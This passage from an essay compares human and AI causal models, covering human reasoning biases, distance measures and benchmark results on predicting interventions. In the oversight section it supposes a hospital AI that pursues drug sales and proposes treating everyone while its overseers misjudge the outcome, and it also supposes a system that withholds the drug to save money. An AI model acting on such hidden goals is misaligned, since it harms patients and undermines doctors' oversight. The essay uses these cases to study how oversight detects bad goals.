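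Participants in the experiment were given the causal graph, and people are much worse at finding one for themselves. Lagnado and Sloman describe a task in *Learning Causal Structure* in which people who only observed a simple causal chain systematically chose the wrong model. They did better when they could intervene.

Choices can also reveal causal beliefs. In Hagmayer and Sloman's experiments (*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*), participants chose according to the causal structure of the situation and treated their own choice as an intervention. An evaluator could therefore give a ward manager the same bed-reservation test that an AI system gets, though a person would tire long before completing as many tests as the extraction theorems require.

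### Partial and inconsistent models

The answers recovered from a person may not fit a single causal graph. According to the Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can tell us anything more about it. Suppose low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Someone who already knows that interest rates are low should learn nothing about the deficit from hearing that savings are high. But people typically still judge a small deficit to be more likely when savings are high.

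*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) reports that more than a dozen studies have found such violations. In its own experiment, 112 students learned about a cause with two effects, both of which influenced a fourth variable. When every link made its effect more likely, the students rated one of the two effects an average of 9.6 percentage points more likely if the other was present, even though they knew whether the cause was present. That is about half the gap between H's and A's predictions for recovery. When one link made its effect less likely, the violation shrank to about 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

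The paper's explanation is that people imagine a small number of situations. They start with those that obviously fit the causal story, such as everything being present or everything absent, and give these too much weight. If one link works in the opposite direction to the others, no situation fits the whole story, so people have no obvious place to start. The theory correctly predicted that the violations would disappear in that case, but it fitted those students' individual answers only marginally better than a version with the usual starting points.

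People may also be reasoning consistently from a richer model than the one the experimenter taught them. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found signs that people made their own assumptions about what could stop a cause from working, which could add variables to their causal graph. Rehder also found that time pressure did not affect the errors, which suggests that more time to think would not remove them.

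People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original experiments, published by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. This *illusion of explanatory depth* was larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures, and averaged about half a standard deviation in two of the studies.

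Expertise does not reliably prevent people from overestimating how well they can explain something. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not their ability to explain everyday topics. A doctor's confidence in a causal arrow is therefore weak evidence that the doctor could describe the mechanism behind it. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls lay explanations coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different.

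In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue that these features are partly adaptations to a complicated world, where a simple model that guides action is more useful than a complete one. People build small models as they need them. A cyclist planning a route thinks of a bicycle as a means of transport, and thinks about the chain and gears only when something breaks. In a ring of dominoes, each one can knock over either neighbour, so the causal arrows have no fixed direction until somebody decides which domino to push. On this view, a person may have no single acyclic graph in their head to recover.

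The evaluator can respond by recovering a separate model for each decision. A person with no general theory of blood pressure may still have a clear expectation of what will happen to a patient who takes the drug.

Lange and Kording also point to evidence that people keep several possible causal models in mind. If they do, the evaluator should ask how likely the person thinks each model is, because the most likely one can give the wrong recommendation. Suppose a doctor gives H a 70 per cent chance of being right and A a 30 per cent chance. The doctor should expect 54.6 per cent of patients to recover with the drug and 55.4 per cent without it, which is a slight reason to withhold the drug even though H favours giving it.

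### How far apart are people from each other?

A distance between an AI system and a person means little until we know how far apart two people would be on the same questions. In Waldmann and Hagmayer's experiment, the students who learned the common-cause graph all had the same records, but their answers about raising sonin still had a standard deviation of 5.9 animals out of 20. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between two of these students was therefore about 8.3 animals. If we read the answers as probabilities, that is a TV of 0.41, more than twice the distance between A and H.

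To set a baseline, the evaluator can question several people in the same way and calculate the distance between every pair's predictions. Suppose five doctors predict recovery rates of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75 with the drug. The average distance between two doctors' predictions is 0.14.

| Prediction with the drug | Average distance from the five doctors |
|---|---|
| A system that uses A (0.42) | 0.18 |
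| A system that uses B (0.82) | 0.22 |
| A system that uses H (0.60) | 0.08 |
| Two different doctors | 0.14 |

A's distance of 0.18 seems much less alarming compared with 0.14 than with 0. The system that uses H is closer to the doctors than they are to each other, because its prediction is in the middle of theirs.

The evaluator also needs to know how much one person's answers vary. A person may answer logically equivalent questions differently, which *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* attributes to people imagining a random selection of situations. The evaluator should therefore ask people each question in more than one wording, as with an AI system.

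About a quarter of the participants in Rehder's experiments made about 60 per cent of the erroneous inferences, and an average over all participants can hide this. An evaluator should therefore report the range of distances between people and check whether the system resembles the careful reasoners or the careless ones.

Even if people's causal models differ widely from one another, an AI's model that differs as much from theirs isn't necessarily safe. Five doctors with different mistaken beliefs will treat different patients wrongly, and a colleague may notice. But if a thousand hospitals use the same AI system, one wrong arrow in its causal graph can affect patients at all of them at once.

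### Three comparisons

Even a perfectly recovered human model may be wrong about the world. If an AI system knows more than people do, its model should differ from theirs. An evaluator therefore has to distinguish the distance between the system's model and the person's from the distance between each model and the world. The table gives these distances for the clinic, measured by TV on recovery, which is the same with and without the drug.

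| True model | System uses | Doctor uses | System and doctor | System and world | Doctor and world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | A | H | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A | A | H | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| A | H | H | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The system and the doctor disagree by the same amount in the first two rows, but the system is wrong in one and the doctor in the other. In the third row they agree perfectly, and both recommend a drug that lowers recovery by 26 percentage points.

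Total variation (TV) distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the system's distance from the doctor is at least the doctor's error minus the system's. If the doctor is off by 0.18 and the system by 0.02, they differ by at least 0.16. Training a system to reduce its distance from people would then eventually make it copy their mistakes.

Only the comparison between system and person can rely on elicitation alone. The other two need evidence about what happens after an intervention, or a substitute for that evidence. Researchers often use current science as the substitute. *The People versus Behavioral Science*, which concerns beliefs about why people obey rules, cites comparisons of lay and scientific understanding in fields from genetics to economics. But *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) stresses that scientific explanations are always incomplete and provisional. A system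 that disagrees with current science is usually wrong, but it could have found something new.

A randomised trial can settle the dispute between H and A. It has to measure an outcome for which the two models' predictions under the intervention differ by more than chance variation. It also has to specify how to carry out the intervention, because the result of an ambiguous one, such as lowering total cholesterol, could support either model.

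Some disagreements will remain unsettled because the experiment would be unethical, irreversible or too slow to inform the decision. Others are about counterfactuals that no experiment can test, even in principle. For example, the two versions of H with different noise terms differ on whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment, and nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. These counterfactual disagreements matter for assigning credit or blame, but not for deciding whether to treat the next patient.

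### Shared beliefs and different goals

A person and an AI system can make exactly the same predictions about an action and still value the outcomes differently. Suppose a system uses H exactly, but its developers have trained it to save money. It treats the price of the drug as equivalent to losing 0.15 of a recovery, so it withholds the drug even though it predicts that the drug would raise recovery from 50 to 60 per cent. The structural distances, TV and KL divergence between its model and the doctor's are all 0.

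Regret, as defined earlier, is also 0, because it depends on which action is best for the doctor's goals according to the system's *model*, and that action is giving the drug. To detect the difference in goals, the evaluator has to calculate regret for the action the system actually chooses. That regret is 0.10 by the doctor's values.

A system that uses A and wants only for patients to recover could make the same choice. The evaluator can distinguish the two systems by checking whether each predicts a recovery rate of 0.60 or 0.42 with the drug. The distinction matters because a trial could correct the second system's beliefs but would not change the first system's values.

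### Why compare AI systems with people at all?

If human models are patchy and sometimes wrong, an evaluator might prefer to compare AI systems only with the world. The main argument for also comparing them with human models is that people can oversee a system only if they can foresee what its actions will do, because when they approve a plan, they are approving the consequences they expect.

Suppose A is true, and a hospital's system uses A but has the goal of selling more of the drug. It proposes treating everyone. The system predicts that 42 per cent of patients will recover, but a doctor who uses H expects 60 per cent and approves the plan. The system's model matches the world perfectly, so the danger shows up only when we compare its prediction with the doctor's, which is 18 percentage points higher. If the doctor had also predicted 42 per cent, they would have rejected the plan, whatever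 the system's goal. Shared predictions therefore help people notice when a system has bad goals, though they don't improve the goals themselves.

For oversight, a large distance is therefore a reason to pause before acting, but it isn't evidence that the system is inaccurate. The person and the system can look for the belief they disagree on, as in model reconciliation, and test it if they can. If the system turns out to be right, the person's model should change. Refusing every plan that a person can't predict would also do harm. If A is true, a doctor who insisted on following H would have a recovery rate 26 percentage points lower than the system could have achieved.

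Oversight doesn't require the human to have a complete model either. The doctor needs to predict the outcomes that matter for the proposed action, and can do so without knowing every mechanism. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) questions whether a world model is enough for human-level understanding. An evaluator doesn't have to answer that question to check whether a doctor and a system expect the same number of patients to recover.

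Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, a doctor who has just read a system's explanation may feel they understand it when they don't, so the evaluator should check by asking for predictions about new cases instead of asking whether the explanation was clear. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. The evaluator should therefore record the doctor's predictions before showing them the system's. Otherwise the doctor might repeat the system's figure, and the distance would fall to 0 without the doctor being any better at spotting a bad plan.

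## How current AI systems do on tests of intervention

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 and 2025 that AI models trained on sequences could predict routes or orbits accurately without a coherent world model. Newer tests therefore check what AI systems predict will happen when someone changes something. Most of these tests compare a system's predictions with what actually happens, and only a few experiments ask people and AI systems the same causal questions. Companies release new models every few months, so each score below applies only to the models named.

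### Video models

Developers increasingly present video generators as simulators for driving and robotics. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, tested nine of them by changing one physical detail at a time. Each of the 319 tests starts from a real frame of a driving or robot-arm recording and uses two prompts that differ in a single detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. Neither prompt mentions the result. The generator makes one video per prompt, and another AI model judges the pair on four questions:

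- Do the videos show different actions, as the prompts require?
- Do they match until the change and then diverge in a physically plausible way?
- Does the background stay the same?
- Do they end differently, in the direction that physics predicts?

The pair score is the average pass rate on the four questions. The AI judge agreed with human labels on 82 per cent of decisions, while humans agreed with each other on 84 per cent.

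| Model | Videos judged singly | Pair score | Correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
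| CogVideoX 1.5 | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

The pair score makes weak models look better than they are. A generator that ignored the changed detail and produced the same video twice would always pass the background question, fail the other three and score 25 per cent, about the same as the three lowest-scoring models. The last column is more informative, though it measures only whether a model gets the direction of an effect right, not its size. In the clinic example, with H as the truth, A would fail such a test and B would pass.

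Cai and colleagues stress that two videos can each look convincing and still fail as a pair, but this happened less often than the gap between the columns suggests. In the 314 pairs where both videos passed every individual check, the outcome was wrong only 8.3 per cent of the time. In most of the failing pairs, at least one video had failed an individual check.

The results also depend heavily on which interventions the test includes. The nine models got the outcome right in 40 per cent of pairs that varied the force or extent of an action, 14 per cent of those that varied how slippery a surface was, and 7 per cent of those that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond mainly to what is visible, and a light cup can look the same as a heavy one in the first frame.

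### Language models in a strategy game

*CivWorldBench* tests whether a language model can predict the size of an intervention's effect as well as its direction. It uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, expand and fight. Researchers can save a game and run it twice from the same point, with and without an intervention. They intervene by editing the saved game, for example by changing a civilisation's treasury, a leader's personality or the frequency of disasters. The model reads the game's history and forecasts quantities such as military strength, then forecasts them again after reading about the edit. The difference between the two forecasts is its predicted effect.

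The score for size is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If H is true, the drug's real effect on recovery in the clinic is 0.10, so A's prediction is off by 0.36 and B's by 0.42. Those errors would give scores of −2.6 and −3.2, but the benchmark's minimum score is −1. A and B would therefore both score −1, and only the separate score for direction would distinguish them.

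The table shows four of the eleven models. Guessing would give a direction score of 0. The last column compares a model's reactions to real edits with its reactions to sham edits that should have almost no effect. This score is 0 if the model reacts equally to both and 1 if it does not react to the sham edits.

| Model | Direction | Size | Real against sham edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
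| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

All eleven models scored below 0 on predicting the size of the effect, so each would have done better by repeating its first forecast. Ten of them did better than chance at predicting its direction. The models mostly predicted effects that were too large. Depending on the model, between 17 and 35 per cent of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the real effect.

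GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested with some software tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. With these, it went from one of the worst scores on size to a positive one, and it mostly stopped reacting to sham edits. Much of the failure in these scores therefore came from not knowing how this game works, and a model might do better in a field it knows well, such as medicine.

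This test effectively measures the average error in predicted effect sizes for chosen outcomes, much like the targeted intervention distance, with the game as the reference model. It uses only the middle of each forecast, so it misses errors about risk. Averaging can also hide one very bad prediction, which worst-case scoring would reveal.

### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

In the video and strategy-game tests, the model receives a description of each intervention. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a method in which participants choose the interventions. People and AI models first explore an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. They then attempt a task in an altered version of that environment.

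Warrier and colleagues applied the method to 43 small grid worlds, some of which resemble arcade games and others natural processes such as plant growth. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- choose the missing part of a picture from six options
- notice when one of the world's rules changes
- plan a sequence of actions that produces a given arrangement

They tested 517 people and five AI models on this benchmark, AutumnBench, and later added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

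| Participant | Average score |
|---|---|
| People (combined score) | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% |
| o3, the best of the first five models | 27.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56 per cent on planning, 44 per cent on missing pictures and 20 per cent on rule changes.

For the human score on each problem, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, to allow for participants who made little effort. On a task marked right or wrong, people get full marks if only five of the 20 succeed. Each model had one attempt per problem. The 50-point gap therefore overstates the difference between a typical person and a model, though people may still be far ahead.

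A low score also doesn't show that an AI system's world model is wrong. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that had the exact rules of every world, and it still did much worse than people on all three tasks. Its world model was perfect, so its failures came from how it used that model. The planning score is close to regret, since it measures how often a participant fails to get an achievable result. Neither measure can be used to tell which belief was wrong, or whether any was.

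The records of how participants explored are more informative about interventions. About an eighth of people's actions were resets and another eighth were waiting to see what would happen, whereas no model in the first group used more than 7 per cent of its actions on both together. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. They also triggered 92.5 per cent of the rules in each world on average, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the five models. Models generally did better in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, which makes sense because a model can't learn a rule from exploration if the rule never operates.

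A newer model, Claude Opus 5, has taken a similar test called ARC-AGI-3, which The Decoder describes as a game whose rules the model has to infer. It scored 30.2 per cent, the highest score as of 24 July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). AutumnBench uses different tasks and scoring, so this result doesn't show how Opus 5 would do on it.

### Does better prediction lead to better action?

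*CivWorldBench* also tested whether models that predict well give good advice. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made plans in 36 games. The researchers compared plans it had reviewed alone with plans it had revised on another model's advice, and played each plan four times for 20 turns. The percentages in the table show how much of the gap between a baseline score and the estimated ceiling each adviser closed.

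| Adviser | Change in game score | Forecasting | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% |

The best forecaster, Kimi K3, gave the worst advice, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best advice despite having the lowest overall score for predicting interventions. Only the ranking by scores for inferring hidden facts, such as leaders' personalities, matched the ranking of the four advisers by the results of their advice. With four advisers and three kinds of score, at least one such match would occur by luck about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that any of these abilities makes advice useful.

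In one example of good advice, Claude Opus 5 corrected the planning model, which had treated a conditional probability of losing a city as a certainty. Claude recommended spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities.

Developers have also tried to improve agents by training them to predict what they will observe next. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether the resulting gains come from better predictions. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, for household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, and varied only the reward. One version earned reward for predicting the true next observation. Another earned it for predicting an observation from an unrelated moment, so it learned false things about the game. A third version earned reward at random, as if by coin flip.

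| Reward in training | Accurate predictions | Success on one try | Tasks solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse than they were without it, yet the model kept about nine tenths of the gain in single-try success. When the agents no longer had a list of permitted actions to choose from, those trained on true observations did worst. They solved 53 per cent of tasks within 64 tries, compared with 71 per cent for agents trained on mismatched observations and 74 per cent for those trained on coin flips. After each of the three kinds of training, agents considered more alternatives before acting and spent far less time repeating the same steps.

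One explanation is value equivalence, since an agent needs accurate predictions only about differences that affect which action is best. Another is that the agents did not always act on their predictions. In one case, an agent holding an apple reasoned that the microwave wouldn't heat it, then used the microwave anyway and succeeded. A world model recovered from that agent's written reasoning would have been a poor guide to its actions.

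In the audit, true observations gave the highest success rate on a single try, which is what matters when a mistake can't be undone, so the results don't show that accurate prediction is useless. Che and colleagues trained only small models. They also cite a 2025 experiment on Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately improved more with later training.

Reka's *WorldModelGym* measures more directly how much a world model's errors reduce an agent's reward. It takes an agent that is already good at a task and lets it act in the real environment while seeing only what the world model predicts. The score is the share of its usual reward that the agent still earns. If an agent normally earns 100 points and earns 70 this way, the score is 0.7, and the model's errors have reduced the reward by 30 per cent. This loss is close to regret, with the real environment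 as the reference. The benchmark covers 125 tasks, including Atari games and robot control. However, the agent's policy is fixed, so a model could score well while being wrong about actions that this agent never takes.

Language models can predict single steps very well in some environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the models predicted the next state in games like ALFWorld with about 99 per cent accuracy. But even errors that rare can add up over a long task, as the simulation lemma shows.

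### The same causal problems for people and language models

Three studies by Hanna Dettki and colleagues come closest to comparing a person's causal model with an AI system's. They use answers that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann collected from 48 students for a 2017 paper. Each problem describes two independent causes of one effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students answered eleven kinds of question about how likely one variable was, given what they knew about the others. The problems don't say how common or how strong the causes are, so no answer is uniquely correct, and the answers show what people and language models assume.

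*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) found that four older models' answers had rank correlations with the students' answers ranging from 0.37 to 0.63. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) tested newer models, including o3 and the GPT-5 family, and found that the correlation levelled off at about 0.85.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of predictions, so it doesn't measure how far apart two models' predictions are. In the clinic, H and B both predict more recoveries with the drug than without it, so their rank correlation is 1, although B's predictions are off by 0.22 and 0.20.

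Some of the remaining disagreement comes from mistakes that people make and most of the models don't. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with the same students on two patterns:

- *Independence of the causes.* If we know nothing about mobility, learning that a society is urban should not change how likely it is to have little interest in religion. The students thought it did, whereas most of the models did not.
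- *Explaining away.* If mobility is high and we learn that the society is urban, low interest in religion becomes less likely, because urbanisation already accounts for the mobility. The students lowered their estimates by only about 10 percentage points, and most of the models by more.

The models also relied more heavily on the causes named in the problem. To measure this, Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers to the formula

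P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Most of the models had stronger causes and a smaller b than the students did.

This difference affects predictions about interventions. Suppose one party has b = 0.05 and another has b = 0.30. If someone removes both causes, the first expects the effect 5 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, a TV of 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to treating the named causes as the only ones. A system that set b to 0 would rule out the effect after both causes were removed, so the KL divergence of its prediction from that of a person who still thought the effect possible would be infinite. Dettki and colleagues warn that such strict rule-following could fail where unknown factors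 matter. But the problems didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the students and the models may have read the question differently.

The models' answers also depended on wording. Adding irrelevant sentences made many models less consistent, and asking them to reason step by step often restored consistency. The students never saw the versions with added sentences, so we can't tell whether the extra text would have distracted them too.

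### From causal judgements to decisions

None of these studies calculates SID, interventional KL divergence or regret between a person's model and an AI system's for a decision with serious consequences. In Dettki's experiments SID would reveal little, because the students and the models all received the same causal graph. The first of her studies does contain enough information for a rough estimate of the other distances. Nothing in the graph influences either cause, so observing a cause and setting it lead to the same prediction about the effect. Dettki and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula to the answers in that study, and its average parameters give these predictions for an intervention on one cause:

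| Answers from | Rank correlation with students | Effect if the cause is set to present | Effect if the cause is set to absent | Average TV from students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.84 | 0.48 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o is one of the two models closest to the students by rank correlation, but it is the farthest from them by TV. By its estimates, introducing the cause raises the chance of the effect by 52 percentage points, compared with 36 by the students' estimates. Suppose the effect is worth 1 and introducing the cause costs 0.40. Introducing it is then worthwhile by GPT-4o's estimates but not by the students', so GPT-4o's regret, judged by the students' estimates, is about 0.04. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro would lead to the same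 decision as the students' estimates, so their regret is 0.

These figures are rough because they come from averaged parameters and the formula fits Gemini Pro's answers poorly, missing them by an average of 27 points out of 100. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle and made the models look more extreme than they are. The models are old, and the students had no expertise in the invented problems and nothing at stake.

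AutumnBench has results for both people and AI models, but each score measures success in the grid world. A person and a system that each solve 60 per cent of the tasks could both be right on as few as 20 per cent of them. Researchers would have to compare answers task by task to find out how far the two agree. They could do this with *CivWorldBench* by asking experienced players and models to predict the effects of the same edits. For the clinic's drug, they would need doctors and AI systems to predict recovery with and without treatment, and then choose whether to treat.
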